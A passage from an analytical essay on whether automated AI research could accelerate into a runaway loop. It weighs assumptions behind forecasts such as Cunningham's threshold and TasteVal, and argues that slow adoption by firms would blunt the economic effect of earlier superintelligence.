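| AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people | Cunningham's threshold | Untrue today; AI still helps Anthropic mostly by assisting people |
| Choosing problems improves as fast as designing experiments | AI Futures Model | Unmeasured; TASTE, which tests a related skill, found no clear improvement |
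| TasteVal's rate holds in frontier research | Both | TasteVal uses one chip and quick scoring; frontier research uses far more chips, often without a clear score |
| The effect of better AI researchers doesn't already include better taste | Cunningham's threshold | Unknown; general ability and taste probably overlap |
| The trend since December 2025 continues | Both | Fits recent models well, but covers less than a year |

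Kokotajlo's other settings also matter, and many of them are judgements too.

Full automation is the easiest assumption to check, because a company could publish what share of its research budget goes to salaries. The assumption about choosing problems is harder to test and may matter more. If models become very good at designing experiments but remain poor at deciding what to work on, limited human attention will slow the whole laboratory, as scarce chips do in the substitution example.

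A comparison of two models on four tasks in TasteVal gives only weak evidence that the rate also applies to less tidy research. Hiding the scores lowered both models' compute multipliers by similar proportions, so it didn't clearly slow the improvement from the older model to the newer one.

### Fast research in a slow economy

AI research could enter a runaway loop without causing runaway growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to speed up. The gains might then be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and come slowly in messier jobs.

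Firms may also be slow to adopt AI that they could use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Suppose superintelligence would eventually raise output by 50%, but firms take 20 years to adopt it, so the gain grows by 2.5 percentage points a year. If it arrives in mid-2030, output at the start of 2040 is about 24% higher than it would have been without it. With TasteVal's date, a year and a half earlier, the gain is about 28%. With the later date but ten years of adoption instead of 20, the gain is about 48%. When adoption is this slow, bringing superintelligence forward by a year and a half changes the economic forecast much less than halving the adoption time.

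The example ignores the possibility that superintelligence would itself speed up adoption, for instance by designing cheap robots or software that can be used without reorganisation. It also fixes the eventual gain at 50%, which anyone who expects explosive growth would consider far too low. Someone who expects AI to remove the weak links within a few years should care much more about the date.

Faster research would also matter more if it spread beyond AI. The January version of Jones and Tonetti's paper includes a case in which AI gives all research a one-time 25% productivity boost. Income after 20 years is then 22% above trend, compared with 4% without the boost. They have since changed the model a good deal, so the exact figures are out of date. AI R&D is a small part of all research, so doubling the pace of research at a few AI companies would have a much smaller effect until their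 models made chemists and engineers more productive too.

Slow adoption could also hold back the research. AI companies pay for chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to using the models would slow both sales and growth in computing. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the software feedback loop is still below its threshold, it will slow down without more chips, and the money for those has to come largely from customers who want ordinary work done.
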